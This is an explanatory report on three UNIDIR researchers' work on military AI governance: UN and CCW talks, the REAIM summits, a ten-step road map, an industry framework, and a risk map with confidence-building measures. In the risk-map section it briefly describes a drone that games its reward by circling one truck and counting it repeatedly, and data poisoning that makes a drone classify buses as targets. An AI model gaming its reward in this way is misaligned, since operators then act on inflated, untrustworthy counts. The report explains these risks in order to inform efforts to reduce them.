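# Giacomo Persi Paoli, Yasmin Afina and Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR on military AI

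## The institute, the three researchers and the UN debate on military AI

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations. It is based in Geneva and depends on voluntary funding. Its Security and Technology Programme develops tools and ideas to reduce the threats that digital technology poses to international security, according to UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*. Giacomo Persi Paoli heads the programme, and Yasmin Afina and Ioana Puscas have written much of its work on artificial intelligence (AI). The programme's proposals include a road map for states, guidance for companies that build military AI, a map of risks with measures to lower mistrust between rival states, and guidelines for governments that want to write a national strategy.

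The proposals concern AI in the military domain, which covers every military use of AI from logistics to targeting. This includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and decision-support systems, which analyse data and suggest options to a commander, who makes the decision. Decision-support systems are already used in war. For example, the Maven Smart System helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

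### What UNIDIR can and cannot do

UNIDIR does research, brings people together and advises. It cannot make rules, and states do not have to follow its recommendations. Only states can conclude a treaty or vote in the UN General Assembly. Newcomers easily confuse UNIDIR with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), a department of the UN Secretariat that organises meetings of states on the Assembly's instructions.

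The institute's influence depends on whether diplomats and officials use what it offers. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI, and UNIDIR published a briefing note to help them respond. It also held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in March 2025, before the deadline for submissions. The second conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026 in Geneva, where the first UN meeting of states on military AI had just ended. The institute also runs an online portal of national AI policies and a yearly fellowship in AI for women diplomats.

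UNIDIR (2026), the conference's organiser, describes it as independent and neutral, and as a channel for substantive input into governance. It gives no example of a rule or national policy that changed as a result. The conference's timing shows that the institute plans its work around the negotiating calendar.

### The three researchers

Persi Paoli spent 14 years as a warfare officer in the Italian Navy and then became an associate director at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he led the work on defence and security technology. He also directed RAND Europe's centre for futures studies, which did scenario planning and strategic forecasting. UNIDIR's *Giacomo Persi Paoli* currently lists him as head of programme.

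Afina is a lawyer who led the work on AI policy at Chatham House, a London think tank, and gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Her doctorate at the University of Essex dealt with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. According to the University of Giessen's *Yasmin Afina*, she studied what IHL requires of those who develop, test and evaluate AI for military targeting. UNIDIR's *Yasmin Afina* listed her as a researcher in the programme in September 2026.

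Puscas is the programme's specialist in the risks of military AI and in confidence-building measures, which are steps states agree on to reduce mistrust and the risk of escalation, such as hotlines, notifications and exchanges of information. She previously worked on emerging technologies at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. UNIDIR listed her as a senior researcher in July 2026, with subjects including machine learning, military human enhancement and the UN processes on autonomy (*Ioana Puscas*).

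### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The oldest forum the three write for is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. A group of governmental experts has led its discussions on lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the group has agreed on some core principles, namely that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for two-tier rules, which would prohibit systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and restrict all others.

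States find it harder to agree on which weapons the rules would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to drop it, since the rules might otherwise exclude a weapon that only injures people or damages objects. India, Japan and Singapore favoured a description limited to systems that identify, select and engage a target, because a looser one might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to each state's interest in broad or narrow rules.

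States also disagree about the legal standing of "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase most of them endorsed in 2025. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that IHL already implicitly requires such control. The United States regards control and judgment as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, but denies that they are existing legal duties. It would therefore see a new text as creating an obligation, while Austria would see it as writing down one that states already have.

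In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the group's draft. The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the decision fell to the treaty's review conference that November. After talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They chose "elaborate" as a compromise because some governments had objected to "negotiate". Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should determine which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate, a division much like that of the two tiers.

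The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down" because it sets no clear course towards a binding treaty. That is a fair reading of the text, and for now the parties have only principles and a work plan. Even so, this forum has the best prospect of producing hard law, since any protocol the parties conclude will bind the states that join it.

### The General Assembly and the wider military domain

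The Geneva talks leave out most military AI, such as systems that rank targets for a human officer, plan supply convoys or sift intercepted messages, because these are not autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly first dealt with this wider field on 24 December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

In its 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from pre-design through testing, purchase and use to decommissioning. The resolution does not cover civilian AI. Beyond that affirmation, the Assembly mostly encouraged states to assess the implications, hold exchanges and help developing countries on a voluntary basis. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly gave its firm instructions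 to the Secretary-General, whom it asked to gather views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", and report back.

Secretary-General António Guterres published the report in June 2025. He had received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, whereas 73 states had answered a similar request on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. The submissions included eleven priorities for future dialogue, among them confidence-building measures, help with building national capacity, and national regulation that would also hold companies to international law. Puscas, Afina and Persi Paoli work on similar subjects. This overlap suggests demand for their tools, but the evidence is not entirely independent because UNIDIR had offered states support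 in preparing their submissions.

Guterres also recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states. The Assembly responded with resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, in which it agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, where no decisions would be made. UNODA was to support the meeting and write a factual summary for the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Two of the leading military powers, Russia and the United States, voted against it, as did Burundi, Israel and North Korea.

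The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that participants considered options including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus on any of these. Russia's representative rejected binding measures outright, while most participants thought further consultations would be useful. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva centre where Puscas used to work, says the exchanges could grow into a single standing forum on military AI, but that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

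### The REAIM summits

The third forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which also sponsored both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, started it. The summits cover the whole military domain, and companies, researchers and officers attend alongside diplomats. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. Both are political documents that governments can choose to endorse without taking on any legal duty.

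The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, when it met in A Coruña, Spain. It produced a list of recommendations, including that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states signed, which is a weak result for a text with no enforceable commitments. The Secretary-General also recorded in his report an objection of principle to the summits, that initiatives outside the UN may split the debate and undercut efforts that include every state.

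Two of the three researchers take part in this process as well as write about it. Persi Paoli sits on a panel of experts that advises the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a body linked to the summits. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies lists Afina among the commission's experts on its page *GC REAIM Expert*.

### Where the military domain ends

The UN debate has not produced an agreed definition of the "military domain". Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI but gives no criteria for distinguishing it from military AI. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* starts by noting that AI itself has no universally agreed definition. UNODA then lists "military and security applications" together, including counter-piracy, counter-terrorism and border security alongside decision support for military operations.

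Asking who uses an AI system does not work well as a test of whether it is military, as Latin America shows. Combat is not the main task of a number of armed forces there, and soldiers spend much of their time on disaster relief, border patrols and support for the police. If everything that soldiers use is military, then software for routing food to a flooded town falls under the same rules as software for choosing targets. Costa Rica has had no army since the late 1940s, so its police watch the border. A surveillance program used there could then count as civilian, even if the same program counts as military in a neighboring country.

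Defining the military domain by function, as the use of force or the direct support of combat, would exclude flood relief. It would also exclude intelligence, logistics and training systems. Combat decisions may depend on these systems, and states named them as military uses of AI in their submissions to the Secretary-General.

The choice has legal consequences, because IHL governs armed conflict, whereas a soldier who stops a smuggler in peacetime acts mainly under human rights law. The Geneva talks concentrate on IHL, so many states welcomed two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where they could also discuss autonomous weapons in law enforcement. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly affirmed that both bodies of law apply but did not specify where each applies. UNIDIR's guidelines for national strategies use the phrase "security and defence", which is broad enough for a country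 whose soldiers do police work. The drawback is that a single strategy may have to cover very different institutions under different laws.

### Whose view a publication gives

UNIDIR's reports carry a disclaimer that the views in them are those of the individual authors and not necessarily those of the institute or the United Nations. When Puscas recommends a measure in a report under her own name, the recommendation is hers, not UN policy, and no state has approved it. Some publications do present the institute's own views. UNIDIR describes its road map on military AI as "the Institute's recommendations", and it developed its guidelines for industry jointly with the UN human rights office.

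Summaries of consultations need more care, because the author reports what other people said. A point in one of Afina's summaries of regional consultations is evidence that somebody in the room made it, but not that Afina agrees or that the speaker's government has adopted the view as policy. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* similarly condenses the submissions of states "without prejudice to their individual positions", and gives his own conclusions separately. The eleven priorities therefore came from states, while the call for a dedicated process was his own recommendation.

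## Persi Paoli: a road map for states and rules for companies

Giacomo Persi Paoli argues that armed forces already have many of the instruments they need to govern AI, and that governments can adapt them now, while talks on new international rules continue. His earlier work at UNIDIR includes a 2019 study, with Merel Ekelhof, of the human element in decisions to use force. In 2020 he was the lead author of *Modernizing Arms Control*, which explored responses to the use of AI in military decision-making.

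He and Yasmin Afina developed the argument in two May 2025 policy notes for the commission linked to the REAIM summits. The British Foreign Office funded the series, but the experts chose their own topics. Two months later, UNIDIR published its ten-step road map, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security* (2025), which has the same title as the General Assembly's resolution.

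### Hard law, soft law and military procedure

In *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) place the tools of governance on a range from hard to soft law. Hard law, such as the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions and national statutes, has legal force. Soft law shapes behaviour without strict legal mandates or enforcement, and between states it includes voluntary norms and confidence-building measures.

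Most of the note concerns a more practical layer that Persi Paoli and Afina call "tactical governance", meaning the internal instruments that defence ministries and armed forces use when they develop, buy, operate and retire equipment. They discuss eight groups of instruments: national strategies and ethical principles, innovation funding, procurement, doctrine, operating procedures, rules of engagement, training, and the disposal of old systems.

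They give three reasons for studying this layer. Geopolitical tension makes new treaties hard to negotiate, soldiers need their existing legal duties turned into practical instructions, and scholars have written far more about treaties than about military procedure. The November 2026 agreement to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons weakens the first reason slightly, and only for those weapons.

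"Soft" is a slightly misleading word for some of these tools, since a soldier who breaks the rules of engagement can face discipline and a supplier that breaches a contract can lose it. The tools are soft between states, because a government can rewrite its own manuals and other governments cannot hold it to them. Many are also secret. Persi Paoli and Afina accept that states may not want to publish their doctrine on AI and suggest an unclassified summary instead. A summary would let outsiders see some of the rules but not whether troops follow them.

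### An example: buying a decision-support system

A defence ministry might buy software that picks out possible targets in drone footage and shows them to an officer. IHL governs any attack the officer orders, and the seller's government may restrict the export. But the software is not itself a weapon, so the country's usual legal review of new weapons may not cover it. The road map therefore includes a legal review for AI-enabled capabilities, "analogous to weapons review", during development and again before deployment.

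Before it invites bids, the ministry can check the idea against its national strategy and ethical principles. An ethics board of lawyers, ethicists and experienced officers could ask whether the project plan addresses bias and makes the system transparent enough. France has had a permanent defence ethics committee since January 2020. Innovation prizes and research grants matter only if the ministry wants someone to develop a new system.

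Procurement gives the ministry its best chance to influence the product. The call for tenders can require explainable outputs, tests for bias and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. The contract can also include training for the system's users. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) likewise describes procurement as a way for states to carry out their policy commitments and legal obligations.

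The ministry has less of this influence if it buys a finished product. SIPRI points out that off-the-shelf systems can be much quicker to obtain, but that the buyer has less control over design and testing and runs a greater risk of fielding something unsafe. A small state with one or two possible suppliers may only be able to accept or refuse the product. Persi Paoli and Afina acknowledge that internal controls are stronger in some states than in others, and that states harmonise them only where this brings a military advantage.

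Once the software arrives, the armed forces write the rules for its use:

- **Operating procedures** set out the checks before a mission, who may activate the system, its operating limits and how to override it. They can also explain how an analyst should interpret an alert, validate the target and refer the decision upwards.
- **Rules of engagement** can let the software flag targets but require a human to confirm each one before a lethal attack.
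- **Logs** record the system's outputs and the orders related to its use, so that investigators can reconstruct a suspected violation of IHL.
- **Training** prepares users for two opposite errors: automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, and algorithmic aversion, or never trusting it.
- **Disposal rules** cover secure retirement or resale. A system that learns may retain biases from its first deployment, so the seller should retrain and revalidate it before another military uses it.

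Persi Paoli and Afina also respond to the common worry that nobody will be accountable when AI contributes to an unlawful attack. They argue that the chain of command already provides the structure to prevent this, because military authority is delegated from political leaders down to the operator, with a procedure at each step. In their view, a specific provision on AI would only be a useful clarification.

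That answer identifies who is responsible for an attack, but it does not ensure that the officer had the time and information to judge the software's suggestion. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026), a joint report with the peace organisation PAX, concludes that decision-support systems make meaningful human control impossible. This is too sweeping, since a commander can allow anywhere from ten seconds to an hour to check a target. But the criticism points to a weakness in Persi Paoli and Afina's proposed rule of engagement, which requires human confirmation without setting a minimum time or standard of evidence for it.

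### Getting technical knowledge into the rules

The other note of May 2025, Afina and Persi Paoli's *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, is about how rules can reflect the technical complexity of AI and still be practical. They argue that current discussions consistently leave out why regulation is needed and how states would implement it.

They attribute part of the problem to how the UN gathers expertise. Open calls for written views let companies and laboratories contribute, but some technical experts never hear of them, and smaller organisations often lack the staff to reply. The call under resolution 79/239 accepted submissions from non-state bodies only in English. It is also unclear how much such contributions influence the final reports. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, some delegations consist entirely of local diplomats who handle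 several other subjects, and travel costs and visas keep out experts from poorer countries.

Afina and Persi Paoli look to civilian AI for possible solutions. They note that the EU's AI Act requires member states to name authorities with distinct tasks, such as monitoring products and protecting fundamental rights, and suggest that a state could similarly make one body responsible for coordinating oversight of military AI. They are more doubtful about a joint international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, because military secrecy would limit its influence on weapons. Such a laboratory might still develop AI for disaster relief or the protection of civilians.

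### The ten-step road map

Persi Paoli, Afina, Ioana Puscas and three colleagues contributed to the road map. For each step, it specifies who should act, what they should do and why. The last column below is an assessment based on what governments usually make public.

| Level | Step | Who should act | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral | 1. Set up a UN process on military AI | UN member states | Whether it exists and what it has agreed |
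| Regional | 2. Use regional organisations | Bodies such as the African Union | Working groups and regional guidelines |
| Regional | 3. Start dialogues between regions | Regional organisations | Joint meetings and their results |
| National | 4. Write and carry out a national strategy | Governments | A public strategy and reviews of it |
| National | 5. Create governance bodies and reviews | Governments | Whether a steering committee or ethics board exists |
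| National | 6. Adopt transparency and accountability measures | Governments and defence organisations | Public policies and accident findings |
| National | 7. Improve data governance | Defence organisations and regulators | Little, unless the rules are public |
| National | 8. Manage systems throughout their life cycle | Defence organisations and contractors | Some contract terms and test standards |
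| National | 9. Train personnel | Defence organisations, with companies and schools | Courses and training clauses in contracts |
| National | 10. Revise doctrine, procedures and rules of engagement | Armed forces | Little, because many of the documents are secret |

The first step is much larger than the others. States could use the UN process to agree on core principles, which they might later develop into voluntary norms. They could also use it to produce confidence-building measures, bring in outside experts and help countries build technical and institutional capacity. The model is the UN's work on small arms, where states adopted a political programme of action and then a more technical instrument on tracing weapons.

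The contributors say voluntary norms would not prevent states from negotiating binding rules on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. They expect a general framework to help, because specialist forums could then focus on their own subjects. But governments opposed to binding rules could claim that the voluntary norms are sufficient, and none of the ten steps guards against this.

The first step has also made the clearest progress. After the informal exchanges of June 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on 30 October that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun report in SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) that states will use the dialogues to discuss which policy outcomes they want. States have therefore yet to agree on the purpose of the process.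 UNIDIR's influence on this progress is hard to isolate, because the Secretary-General had also recommended a dedicated process, and UNIDIR had given him recommendations under the same headings as those in the road map.

Progress at the regional level is harder to judge. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, with France, Kenya and Pakistan as partners and UNIDIR as facilitator, ran five regional consultations before the 2026 REAIM summit, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). The consultations brought regional views into the debate, but individual governments organised them, whereas the second and third steps call for action by regional organisations.

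The easiest national steps to verify are adopting a strategy and setting up an ethics board. But taking either step would not prove that a government had followed UNIDIR's advice. France, for example, created its ethics committee five years before the road map appeared. The ten steps have no deadlines or indicators of success, so they are more useful to an official who needs a checklist than to a parliament or campaign group that wants to measure a government's performance.

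### RAISE and the framework for companies

Companies appear in the road map mainly as suppliers and advisers, and UNIDIR works with them through separate projects. The oldest, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), had just started when *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) set out priorities for that year's REAIM summit. UNIDIR (2026) describes RAISE as a multi-year project launched with Microsoft's support. It involves companies and academic institutions, including a centre at Tsinghua University that holds unofficial US–China talks on AI with the Brookings Institution. UNIDIR based the programme of its 2025 conference on RAISE's work.

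The next project, the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, is aimed directly at developers. Khotcholava (2026) explains in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that the project is needed because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before deployment. UNIDIR put the project online in January 2026 and launched it with the UN human rights office at the REAIM summit in February.

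UNIDIR (2026) announced "a practical and actionable set of voluntary guidelines", but these were unfinished at the launch, and in February it was still inviting collaborators to help develop them. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* called the framework "proposed" and described its principles and guidelines in the future tense. It named areas where company decisions matter, such as system design, data practices, testing and support after deployment, but listed no duties for companies in any of them. The framework is also meant to show governments what responsible procurement looks like, so it could eventually affect contracts even though companies join voluntarily.

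UNIDIR named Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors and said that others had chosen to remain anonymous. It also said that contributing does not imply endorsement, so the list is not evidence that any company has accepted the framework or changed a product because of it. Voluntary commitments also have a poor record in this field, if Privacy International and PAX are right that technology companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. Governments could make the guidelines enforceable by including them in future procurement contracts.

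### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which now brings together its AI work, including RAISE and the industry framework. Earlier that day it held a pre-launch briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan. UNIDIR manages the centre, with expert input from an advisory council and a consultative forum open to governments, companies, academics and civil society.

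Persi Paoli explained the centre's purpose in *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview UNIDIR published for the launch. He said that many of the most advanced practices in testing, risk management and accountability are emerging outside the security field, and that the centre should bring them into it. He listed agentic AI, proliferation and the links between AI, cyber and biosecurity as early research subjects. He also promised closer engagement with industry, guidance for national AI and defence strategies, and a lexicon of AI security terms. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said in the same interview that the aim was to improve coordination, not to create a single framework for all AI governance.

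The leadership of this work may be changing. In November 2026, Francesca Bosco was on the centre's staff list as acting head of the Security and Technology Programme. Persi Paoli was not on the list, although his UNIDIR profile still lists him as the programme's head.

### Microsoft and the risk of regulatory capture

Microsoft helps to fund the Security and Technology Programme, which researches military AI governance, and supported the launch of RAISE. It also contributes to the industry framework, which governments may use as guidance when they buy from technology companies. Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland also funded the programme when it produced the road map.

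In the SIPRI essay of 26 November 2026, Blanchard and Bruun describe the danger as a form of regulatory capture, in which industry's participation turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Their subject is international policymaking, including the First Committee and the REAIM process. They argue that formal control over governance decisions, which states insist is theirs alone, does not guarantee independent judgment. As a safeguard, they want states to deal with companies from "a position of informed authority" and to set the terms for industry's participation.

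They also see clear advantages in involving companies, which often develop and maintain military AI and so know what a system can do and which tests are feasible. Many states have told the UN that industry can help keep rules realistic. The road map's contributors add that companies can share methods for testing robustness, and that people are more likely to support rules they helped shape. Excluding companies would also leave smaller governments with even less technical knowledge when they negotiate or buy.

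Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, support considering IHL at the design stage but warn that states may depend too heavily on industry to make systems lawful. A voluntary framework could encourage this if officials treat a supplier's participation as proof that its product is safe. The testing, legal review and command responsibility that Persi Paoli and Afina insist on offer some protection, provided the buyer has the staff for them.

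Microsoft's funding is not by itself evidence that the company changed any of UNIDIR's recommendations. Several of them would create work for suppliers, including AI risk assessments in procurement and repeated legal reviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that one of the most common justifications for capture by large AI companies is that regulation stifles innovation. Persi Paoli and Afina reject that claim and say that early governance will foster trustworthy innovation. This counts in their favour, but a funder could also influence which subjects an institute studies or whether it prefers voluntary rules, which would be harder to detect.

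The objection applies more strongly to the industry framework than to the road map, because some contributors are anonymous and UNIDIR's February roundtable with companies was closed. Closed meetings are common in this field, and SIPRI (2026) held one between states and industry in September. Companies may speak more openly about failures in private. But Afina and Persi Paoli criticised the UN's open calls because outsiders could not tell how far the contributions shaped the final text. UNIDIR could meet that standard by publishing the comments on each draft of the framework and explaining which it accepted.

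## Puscas: mapping risks and building confidence between states

Ioana Puscas studies how governments could keep military AI from causing mistrust or accidental conflict between them, while the road map and the industry framework mostly concern what a government or company does with its own systems. She led a UNIDIR project on confidence-building measures (CBMs), which produced a classification of AI risks in 2023 and a report on possible measures in 2024.

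At the start of the project, Puscas argued in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a blanket ban on AI was unrealistic. She also argued that national policies and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could not deal with every risk, so states needed something more flexible. She first limited the project to military AI, but by 2024 she had widened it to AI in international security generally, including civilian tools that could help someone make a weapon.

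### The 2023 map of risks

In *AI and International Security*, Puscas brought together risks that specialists usually study separately. She reviewed technical and political research and interviewed seven experts, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. She based the report's structure on a classification of security risks in commercial space missions, and she had four outsiders review the report. Many of her sources come from American research institutes, especially Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

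The map has two clusters of three categories each. One cluster covers the technology and the people who use it:

- **Safety risks** are unintended failures that come from how a system works. A common cause is brittleness, which means that a model performs well in familiar conditions but fails outside them. For example, a model trained on thousands of pictures of ships may still miss a ship in bad weather. Designers can also specify a task badly. If a drone earns a reward for each military truck it detects, it may learn to circle one truck and count it repeatedly.
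- **Cybersecurity risks** are deliberate attacks that steal information about a model, corrupt its results or slow it down. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an intruder alters the data behind a combat drone so that it classifies civilian buses as enemy vehicles. The operators see a high confidence score and approve the strike.
- **Human–machine interaction risks** arise when people trust a system too much or too little, or cannot follow what it is doing. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, confusing displays and too little training.

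The other cluster covers the effects of AI on global security:

- **Miscalculation** occurs when a state acts on a wrong picture of an opponent or a battlefield. An intelligence agency might use a language model to summarise its reports, and the summary might be wrong. Puscas suggests that senior officials may need to know whether AI wrote what they are reading.
- **Escalation** is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict. It can be intentional, accidental or inadvertent, as when a state crosses a line that matters only to the other side. In Puscas's example, an air defence system classifies an unusual glare as a missile attack and responds within eight seconds. Another state's early-warning system detects the interceptors, and that state orders a counter-attack.
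- **Proliferation** is the spread of weapons, or of AI that makes weapons more dangerous. Puscas cites a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who showed that commercial and open-source software could design new molecules, many of them toxic.

Puscas acknowledges that these categories overlap. She attributes the Patriot incidents to several factors but "not to a failure of the system itself". Yet she reports that training exercises had shown that the system could misclassify an aircraft as a missile, and that nobody had corrected this. The incidents therefore belong under safety as well as human–machine interaction. A government that blamed only the operators would retrain its crews and leave the faulty classification in place.

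Attacking AI can take much less effort than defending it. Puscas cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who described a study in which it took an afternoon to build several versions of an attack, each with fewer than 20 lines of code. Developers can retrain a model to resist a particular attack, but this may leave it open to others. If many drones share code, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over all.

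Puscas set no priorities among the risks because she wanted states and others to shape the measures themselves. She does not give a similar reason for leaving out probabilities. Their omission is a serious gap, since one of the definitions of risk she quotes, from the US standards agency NIST, combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. She does compare severity in places, saying for instance that a logistics error may be easier to mitigate than an attack on the wrong target. But a defence ministry that could address only one risk could not use the map to choose which one.

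Although nobody can reliably estimate the chance that AI will start a nuclear war, Puscas could have ranked the risks by the strength of the evidence for them. That evidence ranges from real accidents, such as the Patriot shootdowns, to laboratory attacks and invented scenarios. She concedes in her conclusion that some of the worst cases have not happened and remain partly speculative. Her map is therefore more reliable for identifying possible failures than for judging how likely they are.

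### Lessons from earlier confidence-building measures

CBMs became an established diplomatic tool during the Cold War. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules for naval activity. The term entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act and agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities. Later agreements in Stockholm (1986) and Vienna (1990) added verification, including on-site inspections.

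For the second phase of the project, Puscas asked UNIDIR's specialists what AI policy could learn from other fields (*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Biological Weapons Convention was a discouraging example. Its members are supposed to submit yearly forms on matters such as laboratories and disease outbreaks, but few do so consistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger problem. A form can reduce trust if it contradicts what is publicly known about a country's biotechnology. Scientific advances can also make the forms' questions obsolete.

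In outer space, states struggled to balance openness against national security, and the process stalled. Companies that wanted to protect their satellites began to define best practices themselves. Cyber specialists complained that diplomats were relabelling existing technical standards. Even so, Puscas concludes that voluntary measures can carry political weight, because governments have reacted sternly when others suddenly abandoned long-standing practices.

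Puscas divides CBMs into actions to take and actions to avoid. The first group includes transparency measures, such as notifications and visits, and cooperation measures, such as points of contact and training. The second consists of constraints, and her examples come from European agreements. The 1986 Stockholm Document limited the number of troops in military activities, and the 1999 version of the Vienna Document limited how often states could hold very large exercises. States have seldom agreed to constraints in multilateral talks, so there is least precedent for the measures that would restrict military AI most directly.

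### Ten possible measures and a survey of states

Puscas then listed ten possible CBMs for AI and gave two ways to carry out most of them. She offered the list as ideas to consider and said that it did not necessarily reflect UNIDIR's position. In late May 2024, UNIDIR presented the list at a closed workshop for diplomats from all the UN's regional groups.

The participants scored every option twice on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). "Acceptability" meant whether a measure was politically acceptable and feasible, and "impact" meant how much good they expected it to do. These were the average scores:

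| Measure | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Commit publicly to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| | Share best practices | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| AI safety standards | Hold exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | Create a new international mechanism | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish how reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| | Fund training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
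| Military-to-military dialogue | Discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Support it nationally | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Hold unofficial exchanges between experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Rules for particular uses | Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Autonomous weapons | Write a code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
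| Testing and evaluation | Share best practices | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation | Strengthen national controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | Raise awareness internationally | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| UN expert group on CBMs for AI | Establish one | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The participants rated national strategies the most acceptable measure, probably because a government can write one without depending on anyone else. They expected the greatest impact from agreed principles for high-risk uses, which could include a promise not to use AI in certain situations. Puscas suggests that this option scored lower on acceptability because it would involve a political commitment. Military dialogue, which requires governments only to talk, scored well on both acceptability and expected impact.

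A new UN expert group ranked last on both. Small delegations struggle to attend existing meetings, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". But some respondents gave new mechanisms high scores. States could also discuss confidence-building measures in the dialogues on military AI that the First Committee has since mandated for 2027 and 2028.

The survey is weak evidence of what states in general would accept. Puscas does not say how many people responded, so a difference of 0.1 between two averages could reflect a single vote. She warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The workshop's confidentiality rules also prevent readers from knowing whether China, Russia or the United States took part. Their absence would matter a lot, because CBMs are most useful between rivals. The impact scores record only what diplomats expected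 the measures to achieve.

In the discussion, participants disagreed about where to begin. Some favoured regional talks, which had worked well for cybersecurity. Others thought regional groups would develop separate standards that would be impossible to merge later. Several wanted more help for countries that do not develop AI, so that those countries could take part more equally. One objection was that AI has no agreed definition. Others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon.

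### Could these measures stop a crisis?

This example combines several risks from the map. Two rival states share a tense border. One of them uses surveillance software trained mostly on images from clear days, and in fog it classifies the other side's fuel trucks as missile launchers. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct alerts passes this one on without checking it. The government concludes that an attack is coming and puts its forces on alert. Its rival sees the preparations and does the same. Then one side fires.

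Sharing test methods could help developers discover that the software fails in fog. This measure scored 3.5 for acceptability, but it would work only if the army ran the tests and acted on the results. Procurement rules like those that Persi Paoli and Afina propose would address the problem more directly, because a buyer can refuse a system that has not passed the tests.

None of the ten measures specifically addresses the officer's misplaced trust, even though human–machine interaction is one of the map's six categories. Military dialogues could cover this trust under rules of engagement, and experts could include it in safety standards. The only training Puscas lists is for people who review whether weapons are legal. Armies could also tell each other how they train operators to question a system, which would reveal less than sharing details of the system itself.

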